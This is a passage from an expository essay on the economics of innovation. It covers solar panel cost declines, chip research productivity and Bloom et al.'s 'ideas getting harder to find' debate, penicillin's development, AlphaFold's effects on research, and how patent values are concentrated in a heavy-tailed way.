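"Efficiency" and "silicon used" each combine many separate changes. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, used published histories, patents and advice from industry experts to identify 81 innovations that have affected the cost of home solar systems since 1970. About half concern the panel, and the others concern the rest of the system, including the inverter (which converts the panel's current to the kind used in homes), the mounting, the installation work and the permits.

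They sort these innovations into ten types: better materials, new component designs, prefabrication, changes to how the parts of the system fit together, new tools, new processes, automation, digitalisation, standardisation and legal changes. The panel innovations are mostly new materials, tools and processes, often developed together. Redesigned and prefabricated components are more common in the rest of the system.

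Most of the 81 innovations originated outside the solar industry, according to pv magazine. For example, the method of growing a single large crystal by pulling a seed out of molten silicon came from chip making, and makers of electronic circuits were already printing metal lines through a screen. But most of the silver pastes that circuit makers used in the 1970s and 1980s did not suit a silicon surface, so solar researchers had to develop new ones.

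A count like this does not measure how much the borrowed ideas contributed to the fall in costs. Crystal pulling counts as one innovation although it combines many separate advances, and Kavlak and colleagues say that their main conclusions do not depend on the numbers. The 2018 study put a rough upper limit of 23 per cent on the share of the fall in panel costs that came from outside the industry, by adding the contributions of wafer area, the price of silicon and the remaining plant costs. That total leaves out silicon use, which improved largely because of wire saws, even though the same study gives wire sawing as an example of equipment that other industries had improved. Including silicon use would raise the limit to about 37 per cent.

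The wire saw is also the only innovation whose effect on panel costs the 2025 study estimates separately. The saw slices blocks of silicon faster and with less waste than the older circular blade. At 1980 costs, switching to it would have reduced the cost of a panel from $29 to $24 per watt, with nearly nine tenths of the saving coming from silicon.

The five dollars saved by the saw made up about 19 per cent of the total fall in cost between 1980 and 2012, but only about 6 per cent on a logarithmic scale. By 2012 the silicon in a panel cost 14 cents per watt, so a saw invented then could have saved at most that much.

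The estimate is also for a mature wire saw, and the first ones worked less well. Thin wafers broke more easily, and until the mid-1990s the wire and cutting fluid cost more than the supplies for the old saw. Engineers had to adjust the wire's speed and tension, the abrasive powder and much else. So the wire saw, a single entry in the list of 81, was itself developed through a series of small improvements, much like Watt's engine.

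### When the clock starts

The 2018 study begins in 1980 because solar panels were by then used more on the ground than in space, where quality mattered more than cost. The 2025 study begins in 1970 and deliberately leaves out early science, such as the nineteenth-century discovery that light can produce an electric current. Silicon cells had been improving since the 1950s, before either study's starting date, so neither study could have shown any contribution from the landmark discovery. The same objection applies to measurements of progress in language models.

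The objection is correct, but starting earlier would not fix the problem. Before the first solar cell, there was no cost per watt to compare with, so the cell's share of the fall is undefined. One could instead compare solar with the next best source of electricity, as Crafts compared steam with its alternatives. But in 1980, panels were far too expensive to supply electricity in bulk, so by that measure decades of solar technology had saved almost nothing outside a few special uses. Nearly all the credit would again go to the later improvements. The same is true of fluid catalytic cracking, even though Enos measures from its invention, because the idea was worth so little at first.

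The objection does rule out using these shares to infer the value of discoveries in general. They describe how one technology became cheap once it existed, and they come only from successes. Enos chose processes that had succeeded, and Kavlak and colleagues studied crystalline silicon, the design that came to dominate the market. If a different material had displaced silicon in 1995, a study of solar panels as a whole might have found one very large contribution from a new idea. Kavlak and colleagues recommend public research into other materials in case the improvements to silicon run out.

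*How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (Green, 2019) raises a different objection, about events during the period studied. It argues that the 2018 method overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. This may well be true, and it is compatible with every number in the table, because the method tracks which variables changed, not which events those changes depended on. If a chance meeting led to a factory, and the factory led to larger plants elsewhere, the equation would attribute the savings from those plants to scale, even though they might not have been built without the meeting.

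Even with a perfect starting date, the shares would not show where more effort would cut costs most, because the decomposition leaves out spending. If research had taken 90 per cent of the industry's budget for improvement, its 59 per cent share of the fall in costs would be a poor return compared with building larger plants.

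## Computer chips and the rising cost of each improvement

The solar studies measured how much each kind of improvement cut the price of a panel, but not how much the improvement cost to achieve. For computer chips, economists have estimated both the rate of progress and the amount of research that went into it.

### Three inventions and four decades of doubling

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Physicists at Bell Laboratories built the first one in 1947, and transistors replaced the vacuum tube, a glass valve that ran hot and burned out. For the next decade, factories made transistors separately and workers wired them together by hand. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit by making several components out of one piece of germanium, but he still had to join them with fine gold wires.

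The planar process, which removed the wires, began as a way to make transistors more reliable. Jean Hoerni of Fairchild Semiconductor proposed building the transistor into the flat surface of a silicon wafer and leaving a layer of silicon dioxide on top to keep out contamination. In 1959 his colleague Robert Noyce realised that the layer was also an insulator, so a factory could print metal connections across it. Making a chip with a thousand transistors then took roughly the same steps as making one with ten.

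In 1965 Gordon Moore, also at Fairchild, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, now known as Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and one of its server chips had more than 5 billion in 2014. That is 21 doublings in 43 years, and the later chip was still made of silicon transistors on a printed wafer.

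Most of the doublings came from printing smaller features. Chip makers shine light through a stencil called a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, then etch the pattern into the material underneath. The size of the smallest feature they can print is roughly proportional to the wavelength of the light divided by the lens's numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Engineers cut the wavelength in steps from 436 to 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). In the mid-2000s, when the next step down proved too difficult, they instead put a film of water between the lens and the wafer. This raised the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35, which allowed features about 30 per cent smaller.

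Other changes kept the smaller transistors working. A thin insulator separates the part that switches a transistor on and off from the silicon below it. By the early 2000s manufacturers had made this insulator only about five atoms thick, and current was leaking through. In 2007 Intel replaced it with a compound of hafnium, which has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer.

Extreme ultraviolet lithography is harder to classify. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which a laser produces by hitting droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Researchers printed the first patterns this way in the 1980s, but factories did not use it in volume until 2019. The equipment was radically different. The wavelength was about 14 times shorter than that of the older light,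 but the mirrors had a numerical aperture of only 0.33, so the smallest feature shrank by a factor of only about 3.5. Manufacturers had also learned to print finer patterns with the older light by exposing the same layer several times. The first process using extreme ultraviolet light that the Taiwanese company TSMC sold fitted only 15 to 20 per cent more transistors into the same area, about half a year's progress at Moore's rate. Like fluid catalytic cracking, the new technology was at first worth little more than the mature alternative.

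### Eighteen times the research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the average pay of graduates so that higher salaries wouldn't count as more research. If firms spend $10 billion in a year when the average graduate earns $100,000, that spending counts as 100,000 "effective researchers", even if some of it paid for machines.

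A doubling every two years is an increase of 41 per cent a year, or 35 per cent with continuous compounding, which economists usually use. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by effort. If effort in 1971 equals 1, then:

- 1971: 35 ÷ 1 = 35
- 2014: 35 ÷ 18 ≈ 1.9

So research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues published the final version of the paper in 2020 with the same headline figure.

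The factor depends on whose research they include. It is 8 if they count each firm's R&D in proportion to the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, and 26 on their broadest measure. Intel's spending alone would give 347, but only because Intel was small and new in 1971.

They repeated the exercise for crop yields, medicine and the whole American economy. For each crop they used two definitions of relevant research, and for each disease they counted both publications and clinical trials.

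| Case | Period | Change in research productivity, per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 9 or 16 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 11 or 21 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21, or rising |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 |
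| Cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −5.7% | 12 |
| Heart disease, per publication | 1968–2011 | −3.7% | 19 |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |

Research productivity nearly always falls, but in the cancer and cotton results the size of the fall depends heavily on what counts as research. The fall was not always steady, since research productivity for cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined.

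The last row of the table shows that research productivity across the whole economy fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research effort rose 23-fold, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. If new technologies kept research as a whole equally productive by replacing older ones that had become harder to improve, as electricity replaced steam, growth should have risen along with research effort.

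### The growth equation with diminishing returns

Bloom and colleagues summarise the pattern with an equation that Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, introduced in 1995:

**growth rate of A = α × S ÷ A^β**

A is the level of technology, such as transistors per chip or TFP. S is research effort, and α is a constant. β measures how quickly improvement gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at a fixed rate for ever. If β is above zero, the growth rate stays constant only if S rises as fast as A^β, which means that:

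**growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A**

Research effort on chips grew by about 7 per cent a year and transistor counts by 35 per cent, so β is 7 ÷ 35 = 0.2. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4. Each doubling of transistors per chip raised the effort needed for the same percentage growth by only 15 per cent (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), whereas a doubling of TFP would raise it more than tenfold (2^3.4 ≈ 10.6). By this measure, chips were the easiest case in the study to keep improving. Their research productivity fell so fast because transistor counts doubled every two years.

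Suppose effort stops rising. Solving the equation with S held constant gives the growth rate after t years, where g is the growth rate at the start:

**growth rate after t years = g ÷ (1 + β × g × t)**

Growth slows but never stops. With the figures for chips, the growth rate halves after about 14 years, so transistor counts double every four years instead of every two. In the whole economy, TFP growth of 1.5 per cent a year would fall to 0.75 per cent after about 20 years and 0.5 per cent after about 40.

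The equation also gives the effect of a single permanent increase in effort, which is one simple way to picture automated research. Doubling S doubles the growth rate at first, but growth then slows again. What lasts is a higher level of technology, eventually 2^(1/β) times what it would have been. That is 32 times for chips but only about 1.23 times for the whole economy. (If the technology itself does research, as AI can, then S rises with A, and β helps to determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.)

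Growth does not have to slow when research productivity falls. The forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that people have also become better at finding ideas, and that over the long run this has usually more than made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

### What critics say about the measurements

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) objects that the result depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chip makers were adding transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues also change the definition between cases, measuring improvements in crop yields in percentages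 and improvements in life expectancy in years.

This is a good objection to the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues had already conceded that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate. The objection matters less for forecasting, because living standards have grown by a percentage each year, and Guzey and colleagues accept that the shape of an idea doesn't affect whether a constant number of researchers can sustain that growth.

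Guzey and colleagues' second objection is that the effort figures are wrong. They show that four adjustments could eliminate the 18-fold rise in research effort. The first uses the narrower count, which reduces the rise to a factor of 8. The second assumes that half of the remaining research was on other kinds of semiconductor, the third that talented people left for software, and the fourth that ageing firms became half as effective. With all four adjustments, chip research would have become twice as productive. But only the first is based on data from chip firms, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The adjustments therefore give reason to doubt the size of the rise, but not that the research effort needed increased.

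The evidence on talent is better. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) uses American earnings data to estimate how the average ability of researchers has changed. Researchers who move to other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people who could easily have chosen other work are less able than the average researcher. As more people went to college and the profession grew, it took in more such people. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017.

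A fall in ability of that size would explain a roughly twofold fall in research productivity, whereas Bloom and colleagues found an eightfold fall across the economy between the 1960s and the 2000s. It would still matter for future growth, because ability should stop falling once researchers' share of the workforce stops growing. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that allowing for this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. An AI system that could be copied would avoid the problem, because every copy would be equally able.

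### Is research the only source of growth?

Another weakness of the whole-economy result is that it treats all TFP growth as the output of research. Suppose TFP grows by 2 per cent a year, with one percentage point coming from research and one from practice in production. Research effort then doubles and yields two points, while the gains from practice fall to zero. Growth is still 2 per cent, so measured research productivity has halved, even though researchers are as productive as before.

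Guzey and colleagues give an example of how poorly TFP tracks technology. American TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16 per cent.

Still, other sources of growth can't easily explain a 41-fold fall in research productivity. If research had stayed equally productive and now produced all TFP growth, it would have produced only about one fortieth of TFP growth in the 1930s. For its share in the 1930s to have been larger, research would now have to contribute more than the total, with something else pulling growth down.

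*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for the claim in its title. The paper matches patents to American firms from 1977 to 2021 to measure ideas separately from growth. R&D spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But patents per dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. At a given firm, 10 per cent more R&D was associated with about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 per cent more by the 2010s. Firms whose patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken. The part of growth that patents did not account for declined.

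These results weaken the case that research has become less productive, but they don't disprove it. Patents cover only some ideas, and unpatented ones may have become scarcer. Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. If so, society gets less growth from each unit of research, even though the firm doing the research notices no change.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* blames markets instead. If seed companies breed better corn and farmers don't plant it, yields stagnate even though the research succeeded. The essay cites evidence that less productive American firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones. Goldschlag and Ozimek apply the argument to AI, reasoning that if a shortage of good ideas wasn't what held growth back, millions of AI researchers might not produce a boom.

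None of this undermines the chip result, because a transistor count measures what engineers achieved, whether or not the chips sold.

### Costlier small gains or fewer landmarks?

Research productivity could be falling because each small gain takes more work than the last, or because landmark discoveries have become rarer. Suppose every technology gets harder to improve as it ages, but a landmark discovery opens a new one in which gains are easy again. If landmark discoveries come less often, researchers spend more of their time on old technologies, and the average gain takes more work. Figures for growth and research effort alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

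The first explanation fits chips well between 1971 and 2014. The transistor, the integrated circuit and the planar process were all invented before 1971, and progress continued at the same rate without a replacement for any of them. Small improvements did meet diminishing returns, as Mokyr would expect, and became more expensive, but the industry maintained the rate of progress by spending more on research. The Cornish mines had no comparable growth in demand to pay for more engineering.

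Across the economy, the evidence on landmarks is mixed. Fort and colleagues count a patent as a breakthrough if its wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. By this measure, breakthroughs per dollar of R&D also rose. But manufacturing's share of breakthroughs fell from 73 to 12 per cent, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services reached 66 per cent. This looks more like a new field opening up than a general shortage of new ideas, though a patent's wording is an indirect measure of its importance.

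The U.S. Census Bureau's *Older and Large Firms Produce More Patents* (2026) reports that older firms produce more patents but less influential ones, and that the radical inventions more typical of young firms are declining. This decline could equally reflect a shortage of landmark discoveries or of the young firms that tend to make them.

The two explanations have different implications for automation. If the only change is that small gains take more work, AI that supplies eighteen times as much competent engineering can make up for an eighteenfold increase in that work. If the problem is a lack of new technologies to improve, the same AI would still help, but most of its work would go into old technologies, where each further gain takes more effort.

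## Penicillin and the claim that a few discoveries drive biology

Chip makers kept up their rate of progress for four decades without replacing the discoveries they started from. Biology may work differently. Dario Amodei, a former biologist, estimates in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field.

Most of the discoveries on his list are tools. One is CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a way of editing chosen genes. Others are advanced microscopes, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack cancer. He also includes a few ideas, such as the germ theory of disease.

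Amodei thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He argues that talent limits these discoveries more than money or slow experiments do. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests they come from skill rather than random search. Many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Successful projects often start small, with little support. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once.

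The first of these reasons is weaker than it seems, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money and better equipment for the next. The estimate of one half is a guess, and some of the examples owe much of their value to incremental improvement. Amodei himself notes that CRISPR needed constant refinement to be safe for use in people. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, sequencing a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021. The price halved 17 times in those twenty years, although some of the halvings came from new sequencing methods that might count as landmarks.

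The estimate that major discoveries supply half of all progress also isn't enough to support the tenfold forecast. If the other half continues at its old pace, ten times as many discoveries make progress only 5.5 times as fast (10 × ½ + 1 × ½). Amodei gets the full tenfold because he thinks everything else "mostly follows" from the discoveries, and because the AI he envisions would also do the rest of a biologist's work, which was extensive in the case of penicillin.

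### From a mould to a medicine

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that bacteria had not grown near mould on one of his dishes. Fluid from the mould killed many dangerous bacteria, but its active substance, penicillin, was unstable, and neither Fleming's assistants nor a professor of biochemistry who tried later could purify it. Fleming's 1929 paper mentioned medical use only in passing, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. At the time, penicillin seemed most useful for separating one kind of bacterium from another in the laboratory.

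Little happened for a decade. Then Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across the paper and took up the problem with Howard Florey, the head of his department. The University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution* recounts that Britain's Medical Research Council could give them only £25, so they turned to the Rockefeller Foundation in New York, which gave £1,500. Their colleague Norman Heatley found a way to extract penicillin from the mould fluid by moving it into a solvent and then back into water. In 1940 the team infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four. By morning only the four treated mice were alive.

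So far the story fits Amodei's account well, with a neglected paper, a small team and very little money. But luck mattered too, because few strains of this type of mould make penicillin. Gaynes (2017), in *The Discovery of Penicillin*, reports that a leading American expert had 1,000 strains in his collection, and only one besides Fleming's made it. Even a more talented bacteriologist would have found nothing with almost any other strain.

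The Oxford team grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns, and processed up to 500 litres of fluid a week. In February 1941 they treated a policeman who was dying from an infected scratch. He improved within days, but the penicillin ran out and he died. Supplies were so short that the team recovered the drug from patients' urine, according to MIT Technology Review's *Medicine's Manhattan Project* (1999).

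British drug companies were busy with war work, so Florey and Heatley took the mould to the United States that summer. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer fed it corn-steep liquor, a by-product of processing maize. The laboratory wanted a use for the liquor and was trying it in almost all its fermentation work. By November 1941 the laboratory had raised the yield of penicillin tenfold, and milk sugar roughly doubled the yield again, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *The Rescue of Penicillin*. Even so, by March 1942 American companies had made only enough to treat one patient, and at the end of that year the country had enough for fewer than 100.

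Part of the solution was to grow the mould throughout a deep tank instead of on the surface of a shallow dish. This required sterile air, constant stirring and new cooling systems. The air made the corn-steep liquor foam until the drug company Squibb found an additive to prevent this. Pfizer, which already made citric acid by a similar method, opened the first large tank plant in March 1944. Tanks cut the growing cycle from six days to three and helped reduce the price by nearly 85 per cent, according to Time's *Penicillin Production*, a wartime report.

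The rest of the improvement came from better moulds. Fleming's strain made only traces of penicillin in a tank, so the Peoria laboratory tested others, including some from soil samples sent from around the world. The best came from a rotting cantaloupe in Peoria and made six times as much as Fleming's. Scientists then used X-rays, ultraviolet light and chemicals to cause random mutations, and kept the most productive descendants. Fierro, Vaca and colleagues (2022) report in *Penicillium chrysogenum, a Vintage Model with a Cutting-Edge Profile in Biotechnology* that repeating this process raised productivity more than 1,000-fold. This didn't require knowing which genes to change. Geneticists later found that many industrial strains carry extra copies of the genes that make penicillin.

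The table converts the American Chemical Society's figures for penicillin output and price from units to treatments for severe blood poisoning, which took about a million units each.

| Year | US output, billion units | Severe cases it could treat | Cost of penicillin per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 | $200 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million | – |
| 1945 | 6,800 | 6.8 million | – |
| 1949 | 133,229 | 133 million | under $1 |

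### What patients would have had without the later work

If research had stopped with Fleming, patients would have had only the sulfa drugs of the 1930s, which could be toxic and did not work in the presence of pus.

Wartime Britain gives a rough idea of what would have happened if penicillin's development had stopped with Oxford. British producers mostly copied the Oxford methods, growing mould in containers such as empty gin bottles (the Royal Navy) and milk churns (the drug company Glaxo). In 1944 the United States made forty times as much penicillin as Britain, which implies that Britain made enough for about 42,000 severe cases. Technique does not explain the whole gap, because the Americans also spent nearly $30 million on 14 factories. In occupied France, scientists who had Fleming's strain but few supplies made enough for about 30 patients before the war ended.

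Better moulds and growth media would have helped a lot even without large factories. The Oxford team processed up to 500 litres of fluid a week and ran out of penicillin while treating one policeman. An older paper that Surendranath College (2021) reposted gives a yield of 400 to 500 units per millilitre for an improved strain, and says chemists recovered 35 to 50 per cent of the penicillin. At those rates, 500 litres a week would have treated between 70 and 125 severe cases.

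The rest did "mostly follow" from the discovery, but only in the sense that people had to know about the drug before they could improve its yield. The improvements still took years of work by government laboratories and 21 American companies. The government also had to exempt the companies from competition law so that they could share their methods, much as the Cornish mine managers had done. But the discovery also opened the way to other drugs. Researchers used similar methods to find and produce streptomycin and several other antibiotics in the 1940s and 1950s.

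AI might have saved most of the ten years before Chain read Fleming's paper, which is the kind of delay Amodei has in mind. It is less clear how much time AI would have saved in Peoria, because each test of a new strain or growth medium meant waiting days for mould to grow, and reasoning alone could not have revealed what was growing on a particular melon.

### AlphaFold's effect on later research

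Penicillin is a drug, whereas most of Amodei's examples are research tools. Economists have measured the effect of one recent tool, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which uses AI to predict the shapes of proteins. Amodei cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle for his argument.

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which affects what it does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists had published about 130,000 shapes since the 1970s. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins, and the number of predictions later passed 200 million.

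Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared two groups of proteins in a database of 570,000. About 8 per cent already had shapes determined by experiment, so AlphaFold revealed little new about them. For the rest, it offered a first look at their shape. If papers about the first group rose by 10 per cent and papers about the second by 32 per cent, the second group would have gained 20 per cent relative to the first (1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 1.2).

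The actual relative gain was between 16 and 25 per cent. By 2024 it had passed 35 per cent, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary from the NBER, the American economics institute that issued the paper. This is a large effect for a single tool, but it does not mean biologists produced 35 per cent more research. Some probably switched from proteins with known shapes to those whose shapes were newly revealed, which would raise the relative figure without adding to the total.

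Hill and Stein found no such increase in early drug research. Scientists did not test noticeably more potential drugs on the newly revealed proteins in the three years after the release. The data are noisy, and drug companies often keep such tests private. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists first need to learn more about what these proteins do.

AlphaFold did not replace experiments either. Biologists continued to work out protein shapes in the laboratory at about the same rate, often starting from AlphaFold's predictions. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers building on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures and published only 2.5 per cent more papers. The increase in structures seems to conflict with the steady overall rate, but both results can be true if the most productive laboratories were the quickest to adopt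 AlphaFold. Hill and Stein cite evidence that they were. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, though matching may not remove the whole difference. DeepMind supported their study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the methods and the report.

AlphaFold drew researchers towards neglected proteins, but other AI tools may have the opposite effect. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, an essay by cpwalker, describes a study in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by about 5 per cent. The essay argues that scientists are using AI mostly on questions that already have plenty of data, and that new theories are more likely to come from questions with little data.

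### Trials, manufacture and slow experiments

Someone still has to test and manufacture new drugs, however quickly AI finds them. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, which had encouraging results in a small Phase 2a trial published in 2025. But a drug usually needs a much larger Phase 3 trial before approval, and designing drugs faster would not shorten that trial.

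Scientists can also design new proteins on a computer, including some that attach to cancer cells. To test a design, a laboratory must buy DNA that encodes it, put the DNA into living cells and isolate the protein they make. The DNA alone can cost hundreds of dollars, according to McCarty. If each design had an independent 10 per cent chance of binding to its target, a laboratory would need to test only 29 designs to be 95 per cent sure of at least one success. But a protein that binds to its target is only a drug candidate, and most of the testing comes later.

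McCarty argues that the delays begin long before clinical trials. Putting a new piece of DNA into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. McCarty therefore sees great value in small improvements to common methods. The United States has more than 500,000 life scientists. If each spends 100 hours a year on a technique, making it 10 per cent faster would save 5 million hours a year.

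Amodei accepts that experiments take time, so he forecasts a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting so small a benefit takes a huge trial. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works. They approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a delay of about a year for each drug, with many drugs in trials at the same time.

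Penicillin supports his point. The main Oxford trials involved 15 seriously ill patients and 172 with local infections, and they left little doubt that the drug worked. Shortages of the drug limited its use more than testing did.

It is harder to know whether AI will find many drugs that work as well as penicillin. Even if it does, some diseases develop too slowly for a quick trial. Amodei concedes that this is true of ageing, but hopes that better experiments on cells and animals will reduce the need for repeated human trials.

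Long trials do not by themselves limit how many drugs reach patients. If ten times as many good candidates enter four-year trials, ten times as many drugs come out four years later, provided hospitals can find enough patients. The delay does more harm when researchers need the results of one trial to design the next drug. In ten years, they could complete only two rounds of four-year trials, but ten rounds of one-year trials.

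## Patents: how much of the value lies in the best few

Amodei's claim about biology is about how the total value of all inventions divides between the best few and the rest. Economists can use patents to measure something close to this, because each patent describes an invention and somebody owns the profits from it. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if a few cases hold a large share of the total, as is true of wealth but not of height.

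### Asking the owners

The simplest way to value a patent is to ask its owner, and in the best-known survey of this kind, five of 772 patents held 54 per cent of the total value. Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff asked German companies about patents filed in 1977 that the owners had paid to keep in force until they expired in 1995. The survey asked for the smallest sum for which the owner would have sold the patent in 1980, had they already known how profitable the invention would be (Gambardella 2023, *Private and social functions of patents*). The five most valuable patents were those in the top class, above 50 million marks.

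That figure is uncertain because it depends mostly on the exact values of the five patents in the top class, which had no upper limit. Gambardella calculates an average of 4.4 million marks per patent by counting each patent in the top class as 75 million. At that value, the five would account for only 11 per cent of the total. To account for 54 per cent, they would have to be worth about 700 million marks each.

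Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared several data sets on inventions and new high-technology companies. In each data set, the top 10 per cent of inventions or companies accounted for between 48 and 93 per cent of the returns.

Two later surveys asked inventors for the lowest price the owner would have accepted for the patent on the day it was granted. In the first, PatVal-EU, the median value of 8,217 European patents was about €400,000 and the mean about €3.1 million. In the second, InnoS&T, which also covered inventors in Japan, Israel and the United States, the median was about €340,000 and the mean €4.6 million. These estimates assume that the values are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, the gap between mean and median implies that the top 1 per cent of patents held 38 per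 cent of the value in the first survey and 48 per cent in the second.

The spread of patent values was similar in most industries, but pharmaceuticals had a fatter tail and the largest share of patents worth hundreds of millions of euros. That fits Amodei's view that biology depends unusually heavily on a few discoveries. However, inventors may overrate their own work, although managers gave similar answers. All three surveys also included too many important patents.

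Owners also reveal how much they think a patent is worth when they decide whether to pay the renewal fees that keep it in force. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reports estimates, based on these decisions, that the top 10 per cent of patents held 69 per cent of the value in France, 56 per cent in Britain and 47 per cent in Germany. The bottom half held between 2 and 7 per cent. Renewal decisions measure only the value of the legal protection, so an invention can be valuable even if its patent adds little.

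### Asking the stock market

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, used investors' reactions to estimate the value of 1.8 million patents that American listed companies received between 1926 and 2010. The US patent office announces new patents on Tuesdays. For each patent, the researchers took the change in the company's share price from Tuesday to Thursday and subtracted the change in the overall market.

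Share prices move slightly more in weeks when a company receives a patent. From this difference, Kogan and colleagues estimated that patents explain only about 1.5 per cent of the variance in these three-day returns. They then calculated how much of each company's return was probably due to its patent.

Suppose a company is worth $1 billion, and the calculation attributes a 0.3 per cent rise in its value, or $3 million, to the patent. Investors already thought the application had about a 56 per cent chance of succeeding, so the price rose by only the remaining 44 per cent of the patent's value. The patent's estimated value is therefore $3 million ÷ 0.44, or about $6.8 million.

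In 1982 dollars, the median patent was worth $3.2 million and the mean was $10.4 million. One patent in ten was worth more than $22 million, and one in a hundred more than $121 million. Interpolating between the published percentiles suggests that the top 10 per cent of patents accounted for about 60 per cent of the value and the top 1 per cent for a little over 20 per cent.

Most of the spread in these figures comes from differences between companies. The estimated effect on the share price was 0.11 per cent for a patent near the bottom of the distribution and 1.07 per cent for one near the top, a tenfold difference. The estimated dollar values differ about 12,000-fold, mainly because the same percentage is worth far more at a large company. Some of this difference is real, since a large company can sell an invention to more customers. But the method can hardly distinguish a brilliant patent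 from a dull one at the same company. I would therefore give more weight to the surveys when judging how much patents differ, even though their samples are smaller.

### The Pareto distribution

A common way to describe a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of cases above a value x is:

**share above x = (m ÷ x)^a**

Here m is the smallest possible value and a is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Inventions worth ten times as much are 10^1.5 ≈ 32 times rarer if a is 1.5, and 1,000 times rarer if a is 3.

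The exponent also determines how much the best cases hold. A case must be worth at least m × p^(−1/a) to be in the top fraction p. In a Pareto distribution, the average of all cases above any threshold is the threshold multiplied by a ÷ (a − 1). Multiplying this average by p, and dividing by the average of the whole distribution, gives:

**share held by the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)**

(This works only if a is above 1. Otherwise the average is infinite.)

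| Tail exponent | Held by top 1% | Held by top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |

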